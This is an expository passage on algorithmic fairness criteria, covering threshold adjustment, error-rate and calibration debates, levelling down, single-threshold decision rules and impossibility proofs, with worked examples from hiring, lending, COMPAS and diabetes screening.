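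Hardt and colleagues also argue that fairness rules can give lenders a reason to improve their predictions. A lender that predicts badly for a small minority may find it cheaper to turn most of them away than to collect better data. If it has to approve the same share of good borrowers in every group, its poor predictions start to cost it money. Hardt and colleagues want the lender to bear the burden of uncertainty because it can improve the predictions and its applicants can't. This works only if the lender invests in better data instead of lending less.

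### How to adjust a finished score

The method that Hardt and colleagues propose leaves the model alone and changes only how the company turns scores into decisions:

1. Collect past cases that show each person's score, group and true outcome.
2. For each group separately, calculate the true and false positive rates at every possible threshold.
3. To equalize true positive rates alone, pick a target, such as 80%, and find the threshold that reaches it in each group. Try other targets and keep the one whose mistakes cost the least.
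4. To equalize false positive rates as well, find a pair of rates that every group can reach. A single threshold per group rarely manages this, so decide some cases by lottery, for example those that fall between two thresholds.
5. When a new person applies, look up their group and apply that group's rule.

Our hiring tool already finds 80% of the capable people in each group, so it satisfies equal opportunity. But its false positive rates differ, at 30% in group A and 13.3% in group B. The employer can't lower group A's rate to 13.3% without missing more of that group's capable applicants, because the scores don't separate its strong and weak applicants well enough. To equalize the rates and still find 80% of the capable people, the employer has to raise group B's rate to 30%.

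The employer can do this by interviewing a random 95% of the people in group B who score 80%, and a random 20% of everyone else in the group. It then interviews 304 + 16 = 320 of the 400 who would succeed, and 76 + 104 = 180 of the 600 who would fail, so the rates are 80% and 30% in both groups. The employer now does 1,100 interviews instead of 1,000, but the number of interviewees who would succeed is still 800. Twenty people in group B with high scores have lost their interviews in a lottery. If the employer sticks to 1,000 interviews, the best it can do is about 73% and 27% in both groups, and only 727 of the people it interviews would succeed.

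This also moves the groups' selection rates closer together, to 60% and 50%. McNamara proves that it always does, under realistic assumptions. A group's selection rate is its base rate times the true positive rate, plus the rest of the group times the false positive rate. If both groups have the same two error rates, subtracting one selection rate from the other gives

gap in selection rates = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × gap in base rates.

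Here that is (80% − 30%) × 20 points, or 10 points. So anyone who asks for equal error rates is asking for part of what supporters of equal selection rates want, even if they reject those supporters' arguments.

The last step in the method requires the protected trait, unless the score already has equal error rates and needs no correction. Two people with the same score can then get different decisions because they belong to different groups, which breaks the rule of blindness. Hellman thinks different cut-offs for Black and white people would count as disparate treatment in US law.

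Hardt and colleagues compared lending rules using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They imagined a lender that profits from lending to anyone with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. With one cut-off for all races, the lender made 99.3% of the maximum possible profit, but among people who would not default, Black people found it much harder to qualify than white or Asian people. Equal opportunity removed that gap, and the lender made 92.8% of the maximum. It made 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under equal selection rates.

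Equal opportunity mainly benefits reliable borrowers in the groups that used to do worst. Unreliable borrowers in those groups also find it easier to get loans, which may not help them. The lender loses money, and some people in the groups that used to do best lose out. Equalized odds is harsher because the lender has to judge every group as inaccurately as the one it predicts worst, and reliable borrowers of every race found it slightly harder to get a loan.

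### Hellman's defence of comparing errors

Hellman argues that errors matter more than precision, Northpointe's standard for COMPAS, because precision helps us decide what to believe about a person, while fairness is usually about what we do to them. A doctor can be almost sure that a baby who was in a room with a bat does not have rabies, and still recommend the injections, because untreated rabies is fatal. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one, because the consequences of a mistake are different.

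On this view, a fair tool gives the two kinds of mistake the same relative weight for each group. Hellman proposes checking this by comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. ProPublica's figures for COMPAS give a ratio of about 1.6 for Black defendants (44.9% over 28.0%) and 0.5 for white defendants (23.5% over 47.7%). COMPAS therefore appears to give less weight to wrongly flagging a Black defendant than to wrongly flagging a white defendant.

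Hellman concedes that this appearance is misleading. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, a court would release nearly all of them. If they arrested only people they had good evidence against, the same court, using the same standard of proof, would produce a very different ratio. The ratio therefore depends on who is in each group as well as on how the tool treats them. Hellman sees an unequal ratio as a reason to spend money on checking the data and to ask whether the tool is compounding an old injustice, especially when the group has suffered discrimination.

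The legal scholar Aziz Huq would look at the wider effects. Many victims of violent crime are the same race as the offender, so a strict tool might benefit Black people overall even if it wrongly flags many Black defendants. Hellman replies with the example of an exam that gives low grades to too many well-prepared men. The low grades might help other men by reducing competition for jobs, but that benefit doesn't make the exam fair to the men who took it.

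A critic might object that Hellman divides belief from action too neatly, and might point to one of Hellman's own examples, in which juries could convict a white defendant only beyond reasonable doubt but could convict a Black defendant if guilt was merely more likely than not. This is plainly unfair because the juries would be acting on different levels of confidence. Using a score that means the same thing in both groups, with a single cut-off, prevents this.

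### Hedden's coins

The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, arguing that unequal error rates do not make a prediction unfair. In his example, everyone gets a coin at random and then goes to one of two rooms at random. Each coin is weighted and labelled with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor says "heads" if the number on the label is above 50%. Nobody could predict better, and the method ignores which room a person is in.

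Suppose the coins end up as follows, and land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Land heads (base rate) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads (selection rate) | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads, out of those that land tails | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Predicted tails, out of those that land heads | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
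| Land heads, out of those predicted heads | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Wrong predictions | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

Hedden finds that the method violates ten of eleven criteria, including equal selection rates, both equal error rates, equal precision and equal overall accuracy. It satisfies only calibration within groups. The results differ between the rooms because most of room A's coins are easy to predict, while room B's all have close to even odds. Unequal base rates can't be the explanation, because half the coins in each room land heads. Since the method is obviously fair, Hedden concludes that none of the ten violated criteria can be a requirement of fairness.

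In reply, *People are not coins*, which Hertweck (2023) summarizes under the same title, claims in its subtitle that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. The cases do differ, because a coin's label is a fact about that coin, while a credit score is a guess about one person based on how other people have behaved. Hedden admits that race, unlike a room, affects people's lives and has been a basis for oppression, but says that a single fair case is enough to show that a criterion is not always necessary for fairness. That logic seems right, but it leaves open whether equal error rates might be necessary for predictions about people in groups that have suffered discrimination.

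Lippert-Rasmussen challenges even calibration in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, arguing that we don't think a lack of it entails unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. If an interview panel's rating of "very good" turned out to predict slightly better performance for one group than another, most people would want to know why before they called the panel unfair.

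The most useful reply, from Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, is to treat a gap between groups as evidence of unfairness, without making equality a necessary condition for fairness. How strong the evidence is depends on what else we know about the tool and its setting. Fleisher points out that an auditor who fails a tool for unequal error rates is treating equality as necessary for fairness, and an engineer who trains a model to have equal error rates is treating it as sufficient. There are counterexamples to both. The conflict between the criteria is also less troubling on this view, because two pieces of evidence can support different conclusions without contradicting each other.

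The coin example fits this view well. With thousands of people in each room, random assignment would make the rooms almost identical, so the gaps would nearly vanish. A large gap between two large groups therefore probably has a cause other than chance, and it makes sense to look for it. Hedden accepts that violations may be evidence of unfairness, and Hellman says much the same about error ratios.

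However, an auditor can't finish the investigation with statistics alone. Hardt and colleagues describe two cases. In one, the most accurate score adds points for race itself. In the other, it uses only wealth, which differs by race and directly affects repayment. They prove that both cases can produce the same scores, outcomes and error rates for each group, so an auditor who sees only those figures can't tell whether a score involves racial profiling or relies only on wealth.

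### Levelling down

Making one group worse off can also produce equality between groups. Suppose a screening program catches 90 of every 100 lung cancers in white patients and 70 of every 100 in Black patients. The hospital raises the rate for Black patients to 80 by flagging more borderline cases, but going further would produce too many false alarms. It can still close the gap by ignoring some white patients it would otherwise have flagged. The program would then miss ten more of every 100 cancers in white patients, and no Black patient would be better off.

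Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use a similar example in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* and argue that standard methods routinely do this. Engineers usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies a fairness measure. They lose the least accuracy by changing the model's least certain decisions, in favour of people in the worse-off group and against people in the other. Closing the gap only by raising the worse-off group would mean changing more certain decisions, which would reduce accuracy further.

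Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example from Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, on census data about income. It equalized each of the three measures they tried by raising the figures for one sex and lowering them for the other. An example from IBM's toolkit, using German credit data, did the same. Standard reports give only the size of the gap, so a user would not see that one group had lost anything. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite a study of image-recognition systems in which most fairness methods reduced the average true positive rate for every group. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, identifies cases where a constraint meant to improve fairness makes some subgroups significantly worse off.

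This objection is much stronger for cancer screening than for hiring. A hospital can often scan one more patient without turning another away. An employer with 1,000 interviews to offer can't give group B more without giving group A fewer. Because group B gains from group A's loss, this is not the levelling down that worries Mittelstadt and colleagues. Where nobody needs to lose, they propose setting a minimum instead, such as finding at least 85% of cancers in every group, without lowering the rate for any group that exceeds it.

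### A test in eight settings

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, September 2026) reports a broad test of threshold adjustment. Narla applied Fairlearn's version of the method in eight evaluations, with two or three types of model in each, for a total of 21 combinations. The main measure was the gap in percentage points between the groups with the highest and lowest selection rates. These are the results for one type of model, gradient boosting, when the method aimed for equal selection rates.

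| Evaluation | Groups | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS data) | Race | 85.7 | 57.1 |
| Income (census data) | Race | 30.2 | 37.3 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race | 35.1 | 3.0 |
| Passing the bar exam, processed differently | Race | 34.2 | 1.4 |
| Consumer loans | Income band | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Agricultural loans | Business type | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Healthcare | Race | 9.2 | 1.3 |
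| School mathematics | Sex | 23.7 | 21.5 |

Across all model types, the adjustment narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 combinations where the gap started above 20 points. It widened the gap in 3 of the 4 combinations where the gap started below 5 points. Narla advises companies to measure the gap first and not to apply the adjustment everywhere by default.

The method's success rate on large gaps is probably higher than 9 out of 14. The COMPAS test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and groups this small can produce enormous gaps by chance. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the COMPAS gap fell from 36.1 to 20.0 points and the income gap from 30.2 to 7.8, and the method succeeded in 13 out of 14 cases. The remaining failure was a school mathematics model whose gap grew from 23.5 to 36.3 points. Narla had chosen its thresholds on the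 same records used to train the model, and choosing them on fresh records cut the gap to 0.7 points.

The evidence of harm is weaker. All four combinations with small gaps come from the two sets of loan data, which compare income bands and types of business, not races or sexes. In one of the three combinations that got worse, the gap grew by only a tenth of a point.

How much accuracy the models lost when the gap between groups narrowed varied widely. In one version of the bar exam data, all three models cut the gap by about 96%, but one lost 1 percentage point of accuracy and another lost 16. Some of these losses may be unrelated to fairness, because the adjusted models were also optimized for a different measure of accuracy from the originals, and Narla did not test that change separately.

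The same caution applies to the most striking result, on consumer loans. Before the adjustment, the gradient boosting model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Afterwards the ratio was 0.97, close to equality. But the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income band, up from under 4% overall, when only 20% actually defaulted. A lender that followed the predictions would have turned down poor borrowers more than ten times as often as before.

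## The case for using every trait that improves the estimate

Corbett-Davies and Goel would have used the most accurate estimates and one threshold for everybody in Narla's loan model. They would have accepted whatever selection rates and error rates resulted, rather than adjusting the model to equalize them.

### Where the threshold comes from

A company can work out its threshold from the costs of the two kinds of mistake. Let r be the chance that a person has the outcome in question. If the company acts and the person doesn't have the outcome, the mistake costs F (for false positive). If it fails to act and the person does have the outcome, the mistake costs M (for missed case). Acting therefore has an expected cost of (1 − r) × F, and not acting has an expected cost of r × M. Acting is the cheaper choice when

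r > F / (F + M).

Suppose our employer loses 3 units by choosing someone who would fail and 2 units by overlooking someone who would succeed. Its threshold is 3/(3 + 2), or 60%.

Corbett-Davies and Goel apply this to diabetes in a 2023 expansion of their paper, written with three co-authors. If early treatment is worth 50 times the price of a blood test, a needless test costs 1 and a missed case costs 49 (the lost benefit minus the price of the test). The threshold is then 1/50, so doctors should test anyone with at least a 2% risk.

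The formula has no term for the patient's group. If doctors tested white patients at a 2% risk but Asian patients only at 4%, an Asian patient with a 3% risk would miss a test that was worth having. Because a clinic can test as many people as it likes, the best rule for each patient is also the best rule for all patients together.

The same reasoning supports using protected traits. Asian Americans have diabetes more often than white Americans of the same age and weight, so a single cut-off on a race-blind score means a different cut-off on actual risk for each group. Corbett-Davies and Goel prove that, under some technical conditions, no blind rule is the best when the trait improves the estimates. A company can safely leave the trait out if it doesn't improve them.

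They also notice a tension between representative data and models that ignore race and sex, both of which many people ask for. If race and sex added nothing, a company could train its model on white men alone and, with enough data, use it on everyone. Representative data matter most when the trait is informative, which is also when the case for using it is strongest.

### Separating the estimate from its use

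More accurate estimates need not come at the disadvantaged group's expense. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that a wish for equality should change how a decision-maker uses the estimates, but not how it makes them. A college that wants more students from group B still has to choose among that group's applicants, and it needs the best estimates it can get to do so.

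*An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) models a planner who gives each group a weight, multiplies each person's expected outcome by that weight, and fills the available places from the highest result down. Say a college counts a graduate from group B as worth 1.25 graduates from group A. If the last applicant admitted from group A has an 80% chance of graduating, the cut-off for group B is 64%, because 1.25 × 64% = 80%. Raising the weight to 2 would lower group B's cut-off to 40% if group A's stayed the same, but it would give the college no reason to change its estimate of anyone's chances.

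This holds even when the records are biased, as long as they contain some information about the outcome that matters. Suppose an employer knows that supervisors mark group B ten points too low. The employer can add the ten points back, but only if it knows who belongs to group B.

So the two papers agree about the estimate but can disagree about the threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel start from a single cut-off, while the argument of Kleinberg and colleagues depends on letting a decision-maker who values equality set several. If the law requires one cut-off for everybody, and using race lowers group B's scores, a college that wants more students from group B has a reason to prefer the blind estimates. Their advice to include gender and race "for fairness reasons", quoted in Phenomenal World's *Visible Constraint*, accordingly begins with "Absent legal constraints".

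### Why equal treatment produces unequal error rates

Suppose a court has two groups of 1,000 defendants. In group 1, 500 people have a 10% risk of reoffending and 500 have a 50% risk. In group 2, 800 have a 10% risk and 200 have a 50% risk. The court flags everyone whose risk is above 40%.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% risk, not flagged | 500 | 800 |
| 50% risk, flagged | 500 | 200 |
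| Would not reoffend | 700 | 820 |
| Flagged, would not reoffend | 250 | 100 |
| False positive rate | 35.7% | 12.2% |
| Would reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| Not flagged, would reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| False negative rate | 16.7% | 44.4% |

The court treats people with the same risk identically, but a harmless defendant in group 1 is nearly three times as likely to be flagged. The gaps are in the same directions as those ProPublica found in COMPAS.

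Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. If a court is harsher towards one group, it flags members of that group at a lower risk than other people. Here the margin, the risk at which someone gets flagged, is 40% for everyone. But error rates also count people far from the margin, so, like precision, they depend on how many people in each group have a high or low risk.

The court could equalize the false positive rates in two ways. It could lower group 1's rate to 12.2% by releasing about 329 of the people with a 50% risk, of whom about 165 would reoffend. Or it could raise group 2's rate to 35.7% by flagging about 214 people with a 10% risk, of whom about 193 would have done nothing wrong.

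*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) shows the same problem in American health survey data. If doctors test everyone with a diabetes risk above 1.5%, they miss 1.7% of the white patients with the disease and under 0.1% of the Asian patients with it. Doctors could bring both figures to 0.7% by testing white patients above 0.9% and Asian patients above 2.5%. But no patient can expect to gain from that change, because an Asian patient with a 2% risk would go untested and a white patient with a 1% risk would get a test that is expected to do more harm than good.

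Hardt and colleagues hoped that fairness rules would push companies to collect better data. But Corbett-Davies and Goel show that requiring equal false positive rates can reward worse predictions. They built a model to predict arrests for violence in Broward County, and it ranked Black defendants by risk about as well as white ones. Of two random defendants, one later arrested for violence and one not, the first got the higher score 76% of the time when both were Black and 75% when both were white. Yet the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel then deliberately made the Black defendants' scores less accurate. The false positive rates became equal only when the 76% had fallen to 57%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

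The table shows why. If the court assigned everyone in group 1 a risk score equal to the group's average of 30%, it would flag nobody, and the group's false positive rate would drop to zero. But the court would also miss all 300 of the group's reoffenders, so someone who checked both error rates would catch the problem.

A group's false positive rate can also improve when its situation gets worse. If police started arresting another 500 people from group 1 for trivial offences, each with a 10% risk, the court would release them all. The group's false positive rate would fall from 35.7% to 21.7%, even though 500 more of its members had been arrested.

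A gap in error rates can still be a warning sign, because a court that secretly used a lower threshold for group 1 would also produce such a gap.

### A calibrated lender that discriminates

Even if calibration replaces error rates as the test of fairness, a lender can pass it and still discriminate. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a bank that scores people only by neighbourhood. Some invented numbers illustrate how this works.

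A city has two neighbourhoods, East and West, with 1,000 loan applicants in each. High-income applicants repay 90% of the time and low-income applicants 50%, whatever their race. East has 750 high-income and 250 low-income applicants, and West has the reverse. East is 80% white and West is 80% Black, but within each neighbourhood Black and white applicants have the same mix of incomes.

The bank ignores income and scores each applicant at the average repayment rate for their neighbourhood, which is 80% in East and 60% in West. These scores are perfectly calibrated, because 80% of both Black and white applicants repay in East, and 60% of both repay in West. The bank never looks at race, so it is also blind. With a threshold of 70%, it lends to everyone in East and nobody in West.

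| | Neighbourhood only | Income included |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Loans repaid | 800 | 900 |
| Loans to Black applicants | 200 | 350 |

Because the bank ignores income, it refuses 250 reliable people in West, 200 of them Black. It lends instead to 250 people in East who are as likely to default as to repay, 200 of them white. American banks once did something similar, called redlining, which is now illegal.

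A bank can do the same thing by accident. Corbett-Davies and Goel simulated a diabetes model trained on badly recorded ages and weights for Asian patients. Its scores bunched around the group average, and the share of Asian patients above the testing threshold rose from 81% to 97%, even though the scores were still calibrated. Even a score that ranked everybody backwards would meet Chouldechova's weaker form of calibration.

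Supporters of a single threshold consider calibration a useful check, but their goal is for the bank to use all the relevant information it has. The bank in this example falls short because it ignored income.

### Is this just statistical discrimination?

Economists distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Taste-based discrimination means giving up profit to avoid a group, as the neighbourhood bank does. Statistical discrimination means using a protected trait because it predicts something, as when an insurer charges men more because they have more accidents. A single threshold on the best estimate rules out taste-based discrimination but openly permits statistical discrimination, which many critics consider reason enough to reject the rule.

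Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that a practice should be judged by its results. They accept that using race in medicine could encourage false ideas about biology, that separate scores for men and women could reduce trust in the courts, and that blindness may sometimes be justified despite its drawbacks. Their argument is most convincing for medical tests, where the patient benefits from an accurate estimate. It is less convincing for car insurance, where a careful man pays more because of other men's accidents and most of the benefit goes to someone else.

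A harder problem is that an accurate estimate can help create the difference it measures. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (Patty and Penn, 2022) reviews economic models in which two groups start out identical and an employer's beliefs make them differ. Suppose training costs a worker 10 and a job is worth 30. In group A, training raises the chance of being hired from 10% to 60%, so it is worth 15 and people train. The employer expects few people in group B to have trained, so it sets them a tougher test. Training then raises their chance only from 5% to 20%, which is worth 4.5, so they don't train and the employer's expectation proves correct.

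Better data won't fix this, because the employer's estimates are already right, but a different rule might. Corbett-Davies and Goel mention a theoretical model by Hu and Chen in which separate thresholds encourage the under-represented group to invest in training, until separate thresholds are no longer needed.

Critics also worry that employers allowed to use any trait will use it to keep people out. Rambachan and colleagues agree this is a danger when humans decide, because every extra fact that helps an employer judge applicants also gives a prejudiced employer another excuse to discriminate. But if companies have to disclose their data, training method and decision rule, a regulator can check which facts really predict performance. In their model, discrimination then falls to zero, even though companies may use anything predictive. But the model assumes that group membership predicts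 nothing once all the other facts are known, so it is a better argument for disclosure than for letting companies use race.

### What counts as a person's true risk?

In a conference talk, Shira Mitchell (2019) objected that the phrase "people with the same risk" is ambiguous, because risk estimates depend on which variables someone chooses to include. If the bank knows only the neighbourhood, an applicant from West has a 60% chance of repaying. If it also knows income, the chance is 90% or 50%, depending on the income. Data on savings would change the figures again. Hedden's coins, unlike people, are labelled with their true chances.

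A bank that ignores income can improve its estimates by using everything available and collecting more data when it is worth the cost. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that a short list of facts usually provides most of the predictive power. But this doesn't solve the problem for a group the bank has little data on, such as recent immigrants. The bank's best estimate for each of them will be close to the group's average. If that average is below the threshold, a bank that follows the rule perfectly will turn away reliable immigrants along with the rest.

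A model that knows each defendant's race can learn to allow for bias in past arrest records, provided that the outcome it predicts is recorded accurately. But if that outcome is itself an arrest, the model has no accurate record of the outcome to learn from. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this label bias and think it may be the most serious obstacle to fair algorithms. Rambachan and colleagues also acknowledge that their results assume everyone agrees on what the outcome should be.

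### When mistakes cost more for some people

The threshold was derived by assuming that a mistake does the same harm whoever it affects. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that this can be false. If preventing a crime does four times as much good as detaining someone does harm, the threshold for detention is 25%. If detaining a single parent does twice as much harm, because of the children, the threshold for single parents should be 50%. If detaining Black defendants does more social damage than detaining white defendants, as Huq has suggested it might, the same formula gives Black defendants a higher threshold.

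A decision can also help or harm people other than the person being judged. A diverse class may benefit every student at a university, and easier credit for a poor group may narrow the wealth gap over time. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that either effect could justify separate thresholds. They think a single threshold works best where the effects stay mostly within one community, as when victims of violent crime know their attackers. Mitchell points out that even then the best achievable result may be worse for a disadvantaged group than for everyone else.

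These concessions make the view more plausible, but they also change it. The single threshold follows from one assessment of the harms, and someone who assesses them differently can use the same method to argue for several thresholds.

### Choosing a policy by its consequences

Later work by Goel and others starts from the costs and benefits themselves. Corbett-Davies and Goel looked at a hospital programme for patients with complex needs, using artificial data modelled on real records. The programme had room for about 1,000 of nearly 50,000 patients. When they enrolled the patients most likely to have high medical costs, 758 of those enrolled went on to have them, and 205 of those enrolled were Black. When they also required equal false negative rates, the hospital did worse on both measures, enrolling 747 patients who went on to have high costs and 113 Black patients. Black patients had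 high costs more often, so the first rule had missed a smaller share of the high-cost patients among them, and making the rates equal meant requiring a higher predicted risk before enrolling them.

Equalizing error rates can also have the opposite effect. Among women aged 25 to 34, it brought more Black patients into the programme. But a hospital that wants to enrol more Black patients can decide how many more to enrol, and has no particular reason to choose the number that equalizes an error rate.

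Counterfactual fairness can restrict a decision-maker even more. Suppose a college's applicants could have had any test score if they had belonged to another race. To be counterfactually fair, the college must give the applicant with the best chance of admission the average chance across all those other scores. That average can equal the highest chance only if all the chances are the same, so the college has to admit everyone with equal probability. Ana's insurer avoids this result because race changes every driver's taste for red by exactly 2.

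Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Fair*, propose a different procedure:

1. Ask the people responsible which outcomes they value and how much, including any preference for equality between groups.
2. Write these preferences as a single score for any policy. For example, the score might go up with every person who appears in court and down with any gap in spending between groups.
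3. Estimate how each possible decision would affect each person, from past data or an experiment.
4. Find the policy with the highest score that the budget allows.

Their example is free rides to court in Santa Clara County, California, where missing a hearing can lead to arrest. They used 22,283 cases from the public defender's office and assumed that a ride costs $5 a mile and that everyone offered one attends. With a budget of about $80,000, giving rides where they would do the most good per dollar meant spending $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client. Vietnamese residents tend to live farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more and each dollar spent on them does less good.

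*Designing Equitable Algorithms* uses a similar simulation to measure how many court appearances are lost by closing such a gap. A fictional city has $10,000 to spend on rides for residents with court dates, 5,000 of them Black and 5,000 white. The policy that gets the most people to court produces 730 extra appearances and gives about 30% of the rides to Black residents. Raising their share to 50% reduces the extra appearances to 710. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues don't say which policy is correct, because that depends on how much the city values those 20 appearances.

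Cities can survey residents about such choices, but the answers may conflict. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, think that looking at outcomes is a powerful way to criticize the usual fairness measures, but not necessarily a practical way to choose an action. Nobody knows all the effects of a policy, people value those effects differently, and there is no agreed way to add them up. Checking whether two error rates match is much easier. Someone who believes that sorting people by race is wrong in itself may also refuse to accept it for any gain in court appearances.

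## Why the fairness criteria cannot all hold at once

Proofs that need little more than fractions show that no hiring tool can satisfy all these views at once if men and women have different base rates. Such a tool would have to select men and women at the same rate, misjudge both equally often, be equally precise for both and make no use of anyone's sex.

### Equal precision against equal error rates

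Chouldechova found an equation that links a group's base rate p to the tool's precision (PPV, for positive predictive value), false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR). For a group of N applicants, the derivation has three steps:

1. Np applicants would succeed, and the tool selects a share 1 − FNR of them, so there are Np(1 − FNR) true positives.
2. At a given precision, each true positive comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. In total there are Np(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV false positives.
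3. The false positive rate is that number divided by the N(1 − p) applicants who would fail.

N cancels, which leaves

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

In the hiring table, precision is 80% and the false negative rate is 20% in both groups. The false positive rate is therefore 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 30% in group A and 0.667 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 13.3% in group B. Only the first factor, which depends on the base rate, differs between the groups, so it accounts for the whole gap.

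Suppose the employer finds that gap unacceptable and buys a tool with a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, which still finds 80% of the capable people in each. It selects 480 people from group A who would succeed and 80 who would fail, a precision of 85.7%. It selects 320 people from group B who would succeed and 120 who would fail, a precision of only 72.7%, which gives an interviewer a reason to be warier of candidates from group B.

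The employer can equalize any two of the three measures. It could keep precision at 80% and false positive rates at 13.3% in both groups, but the tool would find 80% of the capable people in group B and only 35.6% of those in group A. The same constraint applied to COMPAS. With base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, equal precision and equal false negative rates would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

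A tool that never selects anyone who would fail avoids the conflict. Its precision is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups, and it can reject the same share of capable people in each, such as 20%. But 23% of the people rejected in group A would then be capable, compared with 12% in group B.

Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of “fairness”*, sorts the usual measures for yes-or-no decisions into three sets:

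- what a decision tells you about a person, such as precision and missed talent
- how people with a given outcome fare, such as the true and false positive rates
- harshness, which is the number of people the tool selects divided by the number who have the outcome.

If base rates differ and the tool makes both kinds of mistake, equalizing every measure in one set across groups makes at least one measure in each of the other sets unequal. Individual measures from different sets can still be equal. For example, the original hiring tool has equal precision, equal true positive rates and equal harshness (600/600 and 400/400), but unequal false positive rates and unequal missed talent.

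A critic can therefore find a measure by which any fallible tool, human judge or interview panel looks unfair. A company accused of discrimination could cite this in its defence, but Miconi warns against using it as an excuse, because the mathematics doesn't show that any particular gap is harmless.

### Why a calibrated score favours one group's weak applicants

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. Its criteria are calibration within groups and the two balance conditions, which compare the groups' average scores separately for people who would succeed and people who would fail.

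If a score is calibrated, the scores in each group add up to the number of people who would succeed. For example, 100 people with a score of 70% have 70 points between them, and 70 of them succeed. Let y be the average score of those who would succeed and x the average score of those who would fail. In a group with base rate p,

(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y).

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. But x = 1.5(1 − y) in group A and x = 0.667(1 − y) in group B. Both equations hold only if y = 1 and x = 0. This requires perfect prediction, with everyone who would succeed scoring 100% and everyone who would fail scoring 0%. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and do not conflict.

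The three scores used earlier (80%, 50% and 10%) show what happens when prediction is imperfect. Counting a score of 100% as one point, perfect prediction would give the 600 capable people in group A a total of 600 points. They get 436, and the other 164 go to the 400 weak applicants, who average 41%. In group B, the capable people miss out on 126 points, which are spread across 600 weak applicants, who average only 21%. When a calibrated model predicts imperfectly, any points the capable applicants miss out on must go to the weak applicants in their group. Group A has fewer weak applicants to share those points, which raises their average score.

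The proof uses only averages, so it holds whether a person or a program produces the scores, and whether or not the scorer knows anyone's group.

### The conflict between each pair of criteria

The criteria also conflict in pairs. Matsui Smola and Smola give short proofs of these conflicts for independence (the same scores overall in both groups), separation (the same scores among people with the same outcome) and sufficiency (the same success rate at each score).

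**Independence and separation.** If a tool has the same error rates for both groups (separation), McNamara's formula gives the gap between their selection rates as (true positive rate − false positive rate) × the gap between their base rates. If the base rates differ but the selection rates are equal (independence), the true and false positive rates must be equal. The tool then selects good and bad applicants at the same rate, so its scores are useless for telling them apart.

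Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, illustrate this with an invented bank. Among its mortgage applicants, 2,000 of 6,000 experienced workers would repay on time, as would 200 of 2,000 young workers. In each group, the bank selects 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who wouldn't. Selection rates and error rates are then equal between the groups, but the bank does no better than if it had chosen applicants at random. Many legal and professional frameworks rely on equal selection rates because the measure requires no record of who would have repaid. Bargh and colleagues, at the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, want organizations to compare base rates before they enforce equal selection rates.

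**Separation and sufficiency.** Sufficiency also allows scores that aren't calibrated, but replacing each score with the share of people at that score who succeed gives a new score that is calibrated in both groups. Among people with the same outcome, the average new score is still the same in both groups. By the argument of Kleinberg and colleagues, every new score must then be 0% or 100%, so the original score must have identified everyone's outcome with certainty.

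**Independence and sufficiency** cannot both hold for any score if the base rates differ. After the same replacement, the average of the new score equals the base rate in each group, but independence makes the two averages equal. A perfect score violates independence because it selects each group at its base rate. A useless score violates sufficiency. If everyone in the hiring example scored 50%, that score would go with a 60% success rate in group A and 40% in group B.

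| Criteria | Scores that meet both when base rates differ |
|---|---|
| Independence and separation | Only useless ones |
| Separation and sufficiency | Only perfect ones |
| Independence and sufficiency | None |

Equal base rates remove all three conflicts, because the employer can always meet the criteria by giving everyone the same score. But they don't guarantee that a good tool will meet the criteria. In Hedden's example, half the coins in each room landed heads, and the best possible predictions still had unequal error rates.

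### Adding blindness

Suppose 100 men and 100 women have the same criminal record, and 40 of the men and 20 of the women will reoffend. A blind tool has to give all 200 the same score. The most accurate score is 30%, which is right for the 200 people as a whole but too low for the men and too high for the women. If the court flags everyone scoring above 25%, it flags women whose risk is only 20%, but if it raises the threshold to 35%, it releases men whose risk is 40%.

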